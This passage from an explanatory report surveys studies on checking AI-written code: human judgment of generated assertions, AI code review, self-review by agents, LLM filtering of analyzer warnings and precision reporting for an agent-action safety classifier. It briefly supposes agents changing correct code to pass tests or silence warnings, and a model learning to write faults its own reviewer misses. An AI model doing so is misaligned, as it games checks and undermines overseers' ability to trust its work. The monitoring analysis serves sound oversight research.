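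The developer who wanted to treat the code as a black box proposed that people take responsibility for the tests. That works only if people can tell good tests from bad ones. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) studied this with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is the line in a test that states what must be true of a result for the code to pass. Each participant saw ten functions, each with an AI-written assertion, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

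In one example, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI-written assertion looks reasonable but skips pairs of equal numbers. If the list contains two 5s and no other close pair, the function correctly returns true, but the assertion fails. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns false, so it would never catch a close pair that the function missed.

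Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, with confidence of about 4 out of 5 in both cases. If half the assertions were correct, about 59% of those they accepted would be correct. Explanations in plain English didn't help overall, and poor explanations made participants more confident than no explanation did.

All the assertions that the study counts as incorrect would reject some correct results, causing false alarms in practice. A developer might notice a false alarm and correct the assertion, but an agent told to make every test pass could instead change correct code to satisfy the assertion. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described what the function should do. These ratings correlated only weakly with how many bugs the assertion could detect (0.18, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), so they were not much help in identifying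 the weak tests that let faulty code through.

### Have agents made code review less careful?

Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, examined the records of 669 developers on 103 projects and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after they started working with agents. This is the change we would expect if passing tests and plausible code make people complacent.

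Awan then examined 228 developers on projects with no agent activity and found the same pattern. This comparison, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change on projects without agents from the change on projects with them. If review comments fell by 30% on projects with agents and by 28% on those without, for example, agents could explain only about two percentage points of the fall. Awan concluded that the decline in review reflected a wider trend and found no evidence that agents had caused it.

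Some habits appeared to improve. Descriptions of proposed changes became 77% longer on the projects that adopted agents, and all three measures of testing rose slightly. These increases may not all reflect extra care by developers, since agents can write both descriptions and tests.

The result counts against the idea that adopting agents quickly makes developers careless reviewers, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Developers in the comparison group may have used AI tools that left no trace in the project's records. If so, AI could have contributed to the decline in both groups, and subtracting one group's decline from the other's would hide its effect. Faster, shorter reviews also aren't necessarily worse. Researchers would have to examine the approved code to find out whether reviewers now let more faults through.

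## Can AI models review code and sort warnings reliably?

An AI reviewer can notice faults that nobody wrote a test for. The simplest kind receives only the lines that a change adds and removes. This is fast, but many faults depend on code elsewhere. For example, a change might make a function return nothing when it can't find a customer. The new lines look harmless, but code in another file needs a customer every time and will crash without one.

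Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's reviewer search the whole codebase and run code. With this access, a GPT-5 model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and training the model specifically for review improved it further. The design was influenced by CriticGPT (2024), an earlier OpenAI system that handled simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for everyday use.

Better information can reduce both missed problems and false alarms, but a reviewer's makers still have to choose how much it reports. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to report every possible issue, GPT-5 found many real problems but also raised many false alarms. The company accepted somewhat lower recall to get higher precision, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. It makes the opposite choice for the automated checks that grade a model's code during training, which can be oversensitive because no developer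 has to read their alarms.

A clean review from a reviewer tuned in this way means only that it found nothing it was confident enough to report. In a talk about the system, Trębacz said people were already starting to rely on its approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how many problems get past the reviewer, and so far the results don't suggest that this reliance is doing much damage.

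### How often do developers act on AI comments?

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate differs from precision because an author may wrongly reject a correct comment. Trębacz recalled dismissing comments as wrong, then discovering after an hour of investigation that the reviewer had been right. Authors also often use Codex to make the change, so a change doesn't prove that a person judged the comment carefully.

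Independent studies of public projects have found that developers act on AI comments much less often. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) compared comments from four AI review tools with human comments in the same projects over the same period. Developers at least partly addressed 60% of human comments, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of AI comments, depending on the tool.

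Some of those AI comments were too vague to act on, such as advice to test thoroughly. But even after excluding vague comments and those that suggested nothing, developers acted on about 25% of the best tool's comments and 75% of human ones. The tools were simple by current standards, and many of the comments came from models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation. The two tools that commented on particular lines did better than the two that commented on a whole file.

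Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, examined newer AI reviewers in 300 open-source projects, using data up to November 2025. They counted a suggestion as adopted if the merged code was closer to the suggested version than to the original. By this measure, developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones.

Many of the AI suggestions that developers didn't adopt had still identified a real problem. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had drawn a reply. Developers had fixed the problem another way in 24% of these cases, and the suggestion was incorrect in 29%. We can't apply these shares to all unadopted suggestions, because more than 85% of conversations started by an AI reviewer ended with its first comment. Developers who didn't reply may have disagreed, made the change, or never read the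 comment.

The gap between AI and human reviewers is smaller when any related change counts. For human-written code, 24.5% of AI reviewers' first comments led directly to a related change in the merged code, compared with 47.6% for human reviewers. Some human reviewers may have written their comments with AI help, which the researchers couldn't detect.

A third study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict these results. It found that people marked between 54.8% and 72.9% of AI comments as resolved, depending on the tool. But this measure can overstate how often developers act on comments, because anyone with the right permissions can mark a comment as resolved without changing the code. It can also understate it. In 114 of 470 discussions of unresolved comments, developers had accepted the advice but never marked the comment as resolved.

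| Study | What counts as a response | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code | 52.7% | – |
| Sun and colleagues | Later code dealt with at least part of the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code resembled the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Somebody marked the comment as resolved | 54.8–72.9% | – |

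Even for a single tool, the measured success rate depends on how success is defined. Google's AutoCommenter flags code that departs from the company's written best practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that suppressing some of its comments raised user acceptance to over 80%, while *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) gives an estimated resolution rate of about 40%. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault are different outcomes.

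In the studies that compare AI review comments with human ones, developers act on the AI comments much less often. A partial exception is a study at Mozilla and Ubisoft, described in *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025), in which AI comments that a human reviewer had accepted prompted revisions as often as human comments did. This is weak evidence about unfiltered AI comments, but it suggests that people don't ignore good advice just because an AI wrote it.

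Developers' replies also show that an AI reviewer can read code correctly and still be wrong about it, because it can't find a decision that nobody wrote down, even if it can search every file. Of the 470 discussions that Cynthia and colleagues analyzed, 67 concerned an incorrect suggestion, and in 112 the developer had written the code that way on purpose. In one of those 112, the reviewer objected that an alert disappeared late, and the developer replied that this was the desired behavior.

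None of these rates measures how many faults the reviewers missed. OpenAI says, without giving figures, that fewer of its merged changes now need a later bug fix, which suggests that the reviewer catches faults people would otherwise have missed.

### When agents review their own code

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, 47% of respondents said their organizations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, ran the survey. Its sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and benefits if companies see review as a bottleneck.

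In the same survey, 82% said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% said they understood the code's intent without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

Studies of project records differ on how much human review agents' code receives. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without commenting. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) considered only merged changes, and found that the share no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written changes. For 40% of agent-written changes, though, the only person who examined the code was the developer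 who had told the agent to write it. Agents' code appears to receive more scrutiny than human code if that counts as independent review, and less if it doesn't.

Self-review is risky because the reviewer may share the writer's mistakes. Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 faults, and two reviewers each catch 80% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second reviewer catches 16 of the 20 faults that the first missed, leaving four. If both miss the same faults, 20 remain. Rajan (2025) formalizes this argument in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* and tests a combination of four checkers. It caught 76% of bugs but also flagged half of the correct samples, because false alarms can add up when checkers are combined.

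OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to write code with faults its own review will miss. Authors changed the code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on changes written entirely by Codex, compared with 53% for human-written changes, and the company concludes that the reviewer remains similarly effective. But this comparison covers only faults the reviewer commented on, so the figures could still be 46% and 53% if it had missed half of Codex's mistakes.

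OpenAI also tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find. It found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's, and when the company gave it less time to reason, its performance fell faster on Codex's code. The test could still underestimate the problem, because an earlier AI reviewer had found all the known bugs before people confirmed them. Any fault that every version of the model overlooks would therefore be missing from the test.

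In the LeadDev survey, 74% said a human always or usually verified what an AI reviewer flagged. This verification protects a team from false alarms, but not from faults the reviewer misses, because those are never flagged.

### Using AI to filter warnings

Teams can also use an AI model to sort a static analyzer's warnings and show developers only those it classifies as real. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested this on the OWASP Benchmark, a set of 2,740 small Java programs. Of these, 1,415 contain a deliberate security fault and the other 1,325 are harmless. Xiong and Zhang ran four static analyzers, and at least one of them flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs.

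One harmless program stores text from a user under one name and fixed, safe text under another, then uses the safe text in a system command. Two of the analyzers can't tell which text the program retrieves, so they warn that an attacker could run commands. An AI agent can read the code and see that the user's text never reaches the command. In other cases, the agent opens a settings file to find out which kind of encryption the program uses.

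The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 running in SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model search files and run tools. It cut the share of harmless programs flagged from 98.3% to 6.3%, but it dismissed 314 (22%) of the 1,411 real faults for which it completed a run. If the analyzers had flagged every faulty program, this filtering would have raised the share of warnings that were real from 52% to about 93%, but about one in five of the dismissed warnings would have been real.

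Real warnings are usually rarer than that. Suppose an analyzer produces 1,000 warnings, 100 of them correct, and the filter makes errors at the same rates. The developer would see 135 warnings, 78 of them correct, and the filter would have hidden 22 real faults among the 865 warnings it dismissed. The filter could still be an improvement if developers would otherwise ignore the whole list, as happened in some early static-analyzer deployments, but it would be a loss for a security team that examines every warning.

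The share of real faults the filter dismissed also varied widely by type. It dismissed only 1% of database-injection faults and 2% of command-injection faults, where it could trace an attacker's text through the program, but 77% of weak-encryption faults and 85% of weak-hashing faults. Weak encryption, weak hashing, insecure cookies and one other type made up about nine in ten of the real faults it dismissed. Judging these types requires knowing which algorithms are safe or how an attacker might behave, and the model often treated the warnings as mere advice on good practice. A team using this filter could go months without seeing an encryption warning and wrongly conclude that its encryption was sound.

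Xiong and Zhang also tried several models and frameworks on about 50 real warnings from open-source Java projects. Three of the frameworks' results with different models show the range, calculated here from the published outcomes:

| Filter | False alarms removed | Real faults dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in OpenHands | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 68% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands | 39% | 0% |

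The sample included only about 19 real faults, so these percentages are rough. Still, someone who saw only the first column would choose the filter that hid two thirds of the real faults.

In a later, much more successful test on 50 warnings from C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real faults. The fixes were made after the model's training ended, so it hadn't seen them in training. Its success depended on searching through several files step by step. When it instead received all the same files in a single prompt, it removed only eight of the false alarms.

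The filter's reliability therefore depends heavily on the model, the way it works and the kind of fault. Xiong and Zhang advise against letting it suppress warnings automatically and recommend using its verdicts to help a person decide. *QASecClaw* (2026) describes a filter that keeps all the warnings in a batch if the AI model crashes, times out or returns an unreadable answer. This prevents a technical failure from hiding faults, but a fault can still be hidden if the model confidently misjudges a warning.

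### Models check alarms but trust assurances

A static analyzer can also report to a model that code is safe, for example because the program checks a value before using it. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested whether models detect false reports of this kind. The study used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each containing a function with a real security fault and the developers' fixed version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged whether functions were vulnerable, in a total of 16,572 audits.

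Liu and Gao built an analyzer that wrote notes on each risky operation, such as reading from a list at a given position. The notes listed the checks that protected the operation and any that were missing. The researchers then varied the notes while leaving the code alone. Models saw no notes, all the true notes, only the true notes about the code that the fix concerned, or only true notes about other code. They also saw two kinds of false note:

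- **A false assurance** claimed that a faulty function contained the missing check. In one case, the note said that line 12 checked whether a number was negative, but line 12 only returned an error code.
- **A false alarm** claimed that a fixed function lacked a check that it actually contained.

A model could expose either kind of false note by reading the function. To isolate the effect of falsehood, Liu and Gao compared the results with those for true notes about the same operations. The first four configurations gave these results:

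| Model | Faulty functions detected: true notes → false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

The drop for deepseek-chat is statistically reliable, but the one for deepseek-v4-pro comes from only 29 functions and could be due to chance. False assurances reliably lowered detection for four of seven other models, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't reliably lower accuracy for any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it for two. A claim that a check was missing often led the model to look for the check, find it and clear the function.

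The models' written answers fit this explanation. The deepseek-chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances, which it often repeated as facts. Two models behaved differently. In the first test, qwen-plus disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms and wasn't misled by them. On new functions, however, false assurances cut its detection rate from 89% to 78%. The kimi-k2.6 model called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes.

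Accuracy can hide how much a model relies on its notes, because a model that flags nearly everything will flag faulty functions even if it is influenced by a false assurance. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards the note's claim. In the seven further models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe" on average, while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The two effects differed by about 16 points, with a plausible range of 10 to 24.

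False assurances may also be harder to disprove, because a model has to establish that no check exists, whereas it can reject a false alarm by finding one. When Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim directly, though, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. During an ordinary audit, it usually didn't try to disprove the assurances. Difficulty still played some part, since the model refuted every false claim about a function in 48 of 57 cases for alarms but only 36 of 57 for assurances.

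In the same test, the model wrongly refuted 45% of the true concerns, compared with 2% of the true assurances. Models that readily doubt such concerns will reject many false ones, but they may also reject true ones, as the warning filters did.

The analyzer's true notes barely helped in this experiment, while false ones could do real damage. Showing all the true notes changed accuracy by only two points, which could be chance. These findings may not apply to analyzers that report on code the model can't see, since the models here could see the whole function.

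Presenting assurances to the model as claims to verify didn't reliably help. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% at first, but on new functions the gain shrank to seven points and could have been chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note didn't help either, even when the line contradicted the note.

A separate verification step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim against the code, and a second call audited the code with a list of the claims the first had refuted. In a test on 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. Detection by qwen-plus rose from 78% to 84%, which could be due to chance. Removing the refuted claims helped less than showing them to the model as contradicted by the code.

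These experiments used single functions and invented notes. False assurances from real checkers may be harder to detect, because they can depend on code in other files. ESBMC gave such assurances in the study of contest programs described earlier, where it passed some programs in which the sanitizers found errors.

### Several approvals based on one claim

A false assurance can mislead more than one model. Suppose an analyzer wrongly reports that a program never reads past the end of a list. Given this report, a coding agent leaves out a check it would otherwise have written. A second model reviews the change with the same report and raises no objection. The tests pass because none tries a position beyond the end of the list.

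The developer now sees a clean analysis, a clean review and passing tests, and may reasonably feel safer than with one of these alone. But the analysis and the review both depend on the same false claim, and the tests don't cover it. A reviewer model from a different company might not help, because Liu and Gao found the same tendency in models from all four vendors.

Even when given false assurances, deepseek-chat caught most of the faulty functions, missing 36% of them compared with 25% when the notes were true. The reviewer's approval is therefore still some evidence that the code is sound, though weaker than an independent check would provide.

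A clean review doesn't show which claims the model verified and which it accepted from another tool, so developers can't easily tell how much weaker the review is for relying on that tool. A written explanation can also be misleading. Some models in the experiment wrote that the static analysis notes "confirm" a check that didn't exist, which a developer could easily mistake for independent confirmation.

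## How should a checker's precision be reported?

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks a command, the user wants to know how likely the block is to be right. Anthropic has published a false-alarm rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%, but precision also depends on what share of the agent's actions are dangerous, which Anthropic hasn't published.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. An agent that attempts 100,000 actions then attempts 100 dangerous ones, of which the classifier blocks 83 and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Only 83 of the 483 blocks are right, so precision is about 17%. (It is a coincidence that the miss rate is also 17%.)

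| Assumed share of actions that are dangerous | Rightly blocked | Wrongly blocked | Missed | Precision | Danger among passed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 170 | 68% | 1 in 580 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17 | 17% | 1 in 5,900 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2 | 2% | 1 in 59,000 |

These base rates are assumptions. An agent that manages a company's servers may have far more chances to do damage than one that edits a personal website. The two error rates also come from different datasets, one of employees' everyday actions and the other of 52 collected cases of overreach. Both rates may be different for other people's work, so the 17% illustrates the arithmetic and isn't an estimate of auto mode's real precision.

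By the same arithmetic, if one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the classifier's fast first stage alone would rightly block 93 actions and wrongly block about 8,500, a precision of about 1%. Adding the slower second stage removes about 8,100 of the false blocks but lets through ten more dangerous actions.

How much low precision matters depends on who handles the alarms. Auto mode sends most blocks back to the agent, which loses little by trying another way. But a user who is notified of a block and considers approving a retry needs to know whether blocks are right two thirds of the time or one time in fifty.

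### What can 52 cases show?

Nine misses in 52 cases is 17%, but another 52 cases would probably give a different count. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. With *p* for the observed share, *n* for the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, one common version, the Wilson interval, has the limits

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

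For nine misses in 52 cases, the limits on the miss rate are about 9% and 30%. The number of missed actions in the middle row of the table could therefore be from 9 to 30. Narrowing the range to about five percentage points either side of 17% would take roughly 220 cases.

Testing a checker on more cases helps only if they are the kind of case the estimate is meant to cover. The classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, which gives a narrow interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. But that interval applies to artificial leaks, not to how often the classifier misreads a vague request from a real user.

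Makers should publish counts as well as percentages. Anthropic reports that the first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 cases, which isn't a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The company may have averaged several runs, in which case the 17% could be an average too. Readers need the counts and the number of runs to calculate a proper interval.

Uncertainty about the base rate of dangerous actions affects precision far more than uncertainty from the small sample. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the miss rate from 9% to 30% reduces precision only from 18% to 15%. Lowering the base rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 reduces precision from 68% to 2%.

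A team can estimate precision without guessing the base rate by taking a random sample of the blocks in its own agents' work and judging whether each was correct. If it judged 200 blocks and found 34 correct, the estimated precision would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 23%.

Recall is much harder to estimate from everyday use, because dangerous actions are rare among those that pass. Suppose the team also examines 1,000 passed actions and finds nothing wrong. If 0.3% of passed actions were dangerous, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none in the sample, so the team can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. In 100,000 actions, the checker could therefore have missed nearly 300 dangerous ones while correctly blocking 83, which would put recall as low as 22%. Makers therefore have to test recall on a set of known dangerous actions, even though these may not resemble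 what users' agents do.

### What do fix rates and clicks measure?

Judging a static analyzer's warnings by hand takes time, so companies often evaluate the analyzer by what developers do with them. In *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues consider it infeasible to measure precision and recall on industrial code because nobody has a reliable record of which code is faulty. That is a serious obstacle to measuring recall, but a company can estimate precision by judging only a sample of the warnings.

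| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Precision from labeled alarms | Sampled alarms that reviewers judge correct | Reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct, and a test set may contain more faults than everyday code |
| Fix rate | Warnings that disappear before the developer merges the change | Developers fix easy problems and postpone hard ones |
| "Not useful" rate | Complaints, as a share of clicks or of all warnings | Most developers click nothing |

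Amazon's CodeGuru Reviewer comments on changed lines during code review. Amazon counts a rule as fixed in a review if the tool raised a warning under that rule on an earlier version of the change but not on the merged version. If a developer fixes only two of three warnings under a rule, Amazon counts that rule as not fixed.

Luo and colleagues explain that this measure favors warnings that are easy to fix. Developers can usually remove a password from their code with little trouble, so warnings about passwords tend to have a high fix rate. Warnings about weak encryption have a much lower one, because the program at the other end of a connection may expect the old algorithm, and changing only one side could break the system. A correct warning may therefore go unfixed for months.

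The fix rate may become less informative as coding agents take over repairs. If a team told its agent to clear every warning before merging, the fix rate would approach 100% even if the agent was changing correct code to silence false alarms.

Clicks record even less of what developers think. *Case Study on Data-driven Deployment of Program Analysis* (Ljungberg, Åkerman et al., 2021) reports that Google's Tricorder produced an average of 93,000 results a day in 2014. Developers clicked "Please fix" 716 times a day and "Not useful" 48 times. "Not useful" made up 6% of these clicks, but the clicks covered only about 0.8% of results.

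A checker's reported precision also depends on the denominator. Ljungberg and colleagues built a similar system, called MEAN, at a company with more than 3,000 employees. They switched off a category of warnings if developers marked more than 5% of its published comments as not useful. This limit is not necessarily stricter than Google's 10% limit, because Google divides complaints by clicks. If Google had divided its 48 complaints by all results, as MEAN does, the rate would have been 0.05%.

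MEAN's builders waited for 100 comments before trusting a category's percentage, but they could switch off a category with fewer comments after five complaints. They also estimated how many comments developers had used by comparing the comments on the first and last versions of each change. This method would count a comment as used even if it disappeared because the developer deleted the code for another reason.

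### Following a rule for a year

A falling fix rate can be a sign that a rule is working. Luo and colleagues followed developers for up to 12 months after their first warning from a rule. For each later merged change that the rule could have flagged, they recorded whether the developer had written acceptable code from the start, fixed a warning or left it.

One of their five rules warns about programs that open a stream of files without closing it, which can eventually cause a crash. It warned 246 developers, and 142 (58%) fixed the problem before merging. Later, 62 of the 246 made another change involving the same kind of code. Of these, 48 wrote acceptable code without being warned. The other 14 were warned again, and only four fixed the problem.

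The fix rate among warned developers halved, from 58% to 29%, even though most of the developers no longer triggered the rule. Those who had learned the rule were no longer counted, and the remaining warnings went to people less willing to follow it.

Luo and colleagues call an acceptable change of this kind a "true negative". They exclude code that has nothing to do with the rule, which would otherwise dominate the count. For all five rules, the share of relevant changes in which developers fixed a warning settled at around 20%, so that share couldn't distinguish good rules from bad ones. True negatives separated them much better. Among developers with at least three relevant changes, 19% left the file-stream problem in place in at least half of their later changes. The figure was 81% for a rule about naming a storage location's expected owner, which developers don't always know.

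Written feedback also missed differences between rules. Two rules concerned failures in batch operations, one for a message queue and the other for a database. Developers commented about equally favorably on both, but 46% mostly ignored the message-queue rule, compared with 28% for the database rule. Luo and colleagues suggest that developers take database failures more seriously. Developers who had adopted a rule no longer received warnings from it to comment on.

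The method measures whether developers adopt a rule, not how precise the checker is. A mistaken rule that everybody obeyed would score well, and so would a rule that missed many faults, because each miss would count as a true negative. The study also had no comparison group. It included developers only after they had triggered a warning, and some may have slipped once in code they usually wrote correctly. Those developers would have appeared to learn from the warning even if they had ignored it. Luo and colleagues say their results aren't meant to be statistically significant, partly because few developers used the same functions repeatedly.

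When an agent writes the code, true negatives might rise only because someone added the rule to the agent's instructions. That would still help the team, but it wouldn't show that the developers had learned anything.

### Which numbers help users?

Even an accurate figure can confuse people if it doesn't measure what they need to know. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 students a simulated drone mission. In each ten-second trial, students steered with a joystick while an automated detector searched four photographs for a person. The detector either announced "Danger" or stayed silent. Students could trust it without checking or switch screens to check the photographs, which interrupted their steering.

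Every student used a weaker detector and a better one, for 50 trials each. The researchers described the detectors' accuracy differently to three groups:

| What students learned | Weaker detector | Silences accepted unchecked | Better detector | Silences accepted unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | Alarms right 54% of the time, silences 92% | 84% | Alarms 78%, silences 97% | 91% |
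| Overall success | Right 74% of the time | 47% | Right 90% of the time | 80% |
| Success by true state | Flags 87% of threats, passes 69% of safe trials | 38% | Flags 93%, passes 89% | 60% |

All three groups used the same detectors. Students in the last group kept checking the photographs when the detector was silent, although silence was nearly always right. To work out how far to trust that silence, they would have had to combine their figures with the share of trials that contained a threat (30%), which the researchers hadn't given them. The extra checking hurt their steering. With the better detector, they averaged 11.4 points out of 15 per trial, compared with 12.2 in each of the other groups.

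The benefit of better information was narrow. Knowing the predictive values had no reliable effect on how much students trusted the detector, how often they followed alarms without checking, or how accurately they identified threats. Students who knew them also did not score reliably higher than those who knew only the overall success rate.

That last result may not apply to checkers that look for rare faults. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, auto mode's published error rates imply that 99.6% of its verdicts are correct, but only 17% of its blocks are correct.

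Schuler's reanalysis of the data found that predictive values helped students treat alarms and silences differently. In the second half of the trials with the weaker detector, 14 of the 20 students who knew the predictive values accepted nearly every silence without checking, and 11 checked nearly every alarm. Only two students in one of the other groups and five in the other accepted nearly every silence.

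### When telling people didn't help

Schuler then ran a longer experiment, with 78 students and 100 trials each. An alarm was correct 67% of the time, and the absence of an alarm was correct 75% of the time. One group learned these values in advance as percentages, another learned them as frequencies, and a third learned nothing in advance. This difference had no reliable effect on total performance. In the last 25 trials, the groups averaged 280, 284 and 276 points, respectively, out of a possible 375.

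Students found out after every trial whether they had been right, so the uninformed group could learn the detector's accuracy from experience. Students who were given the figures adjusted slightly sooner. More students in the frequency group accepted nearly every silence, but this wasn't clearly an improvement, since a quarter of silences were wrong. The comparison is also imperfect because the data for the uninformed group came from an earlier experiment.

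Direct experience can outweigh what people hear beforehand. In a study Schuler describes, Barg-Walkow and Rogers gave some participants incorrect statements about an aid's reliability. The statements had no effect on how much people followed its alarms or relied on its silence over the next two or four days. Developers seldom get such quick feedback on merged code, so published figures might matter more to them, but neither experiment tested this.

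Frequencies do make it easier to calculate a predictive value. In another study Schuler describes, 48 physicians had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They answered correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given natural frequencies, which are counts from one whole group of people.

For auto mode, the two versions might read:

- **Probabilities:** 0.1% of actions are dangerous. The classifier blocks 83% of dangerous actions and 0.4% of harmless ones.
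- **Natural frequencies:** Of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous. The classifier blocks 83 of these and 400 of the others.

The physicians still got more than half of their answers wrong when they were given natural frequencies. A checker's maker would do better to finish the calculation and report that 83 of 483 blocks are right.

### Strong and weak alarms

A checker can also label its alarms by strength. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* with 44 students who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected 100 containers and raised 68 alerts. Students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container and couldn't check whether an alert was right. After a practice session, the researchers told them how often each kind of alert was correct.

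| Alarm system | Alert | Precision | Alerts students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three levels | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two alarm levels than with one, and the fewest with three, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. They still missed about as many faulty containers with graded alarms as without them.

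With three alert levels, students responded to yellow alerts almost as if there were no alert. If people ignore the weakest alerts, the system could leave them out. *Do we really need more stages?* tested this in a similar experiment with 60 students. One group had a single-level alarm with a higher threshold and a precision of 69%. The higher threshold made the system miss more faults, but that group missed the fewest faults overall because they acted on every alarm. This supports showing developers fewer, stronger warnings if they have no time to check them. Developers who can open the flagged line may still get some value from a weak warning.

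Graded advice may do harm when a checker is already good. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) compared simple and graded advice about images of baggage. When the system was right 90% of the time, participants with graded advice distinguished dangerous from safe bags less well than the system did alone (*d*′ of 1.87 against 2.56). With simple alarms, participants slightly outperformed the system. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so the result needs repeating.

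Another option is to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to people. In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that this captured nearly all the benefit, and that also showing people the AI's predictions for the remaining cases added almost nothing. People gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement.

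### A worked report

A checker's maker should report enough for readers to work out what the checker would do in their own setting. The middle column below is an invented example for an action classifier after one month of use. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| Item | Invented classifier | What Anthropic published for auto mode in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in use | 34 of 200 randomly chosen blocks correct: 17% (12–23%) | Not given |
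| Recall and test set | 170 of 200 known dangerous actions blocked: 85% (79–89%). Cases from refusals and incident reports, none used for tuning | 83% of 52 real cases and 94% of 1,000 artificial leaks, without intervals |
| Base rate in use | About 1 in 1,000 (estimated) | Not given |
| Negative predictive value | No danger found in 2,000 randomly chosen passes: at least 99.85% | Not given |
| Coverage | Examined 100,000 of 125,000 actions; skipped file reads and edits inside the project | A list of what the classifier skips, but not how often |
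| Severity | Blocked 57 of 60 severe actions (95%) and 113 of 140 others (81%) | Not given |
| Date, version and settings | October 2026, version 2.1, default rules | The model behind the classifier (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and its default rules |

The maker can estimate the base rate from the other figures. Suppose the classifier blocked 480 actions that month. If 17% of those blocks were correct, it stopped about 82 dangerous actions. If its recall was 85%, there were about 96 dangerous actions in total, or roughly 1 in every 1,000 actions, and about 14 got through. The estimate holds only if the test cases resemble the dangerous actions in real use.

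At this base rate, even a classifier that passed every action would have a negative predictive value of 99.9%, so a sample of 2,000 passes is too small to show that the actions this classifier passes are any safer than actions in general. The report should therefore give the base rate alongside the negative predictive value.

A report of a checker's precision should include the checker's settings, because they can change the error rates. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in. A company that hasn't added its own servers and storage to the trusted list may see a higher rate of false blocks than the published one.

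Averages can also hide weak spots, so the report should divide its results by kind of action:

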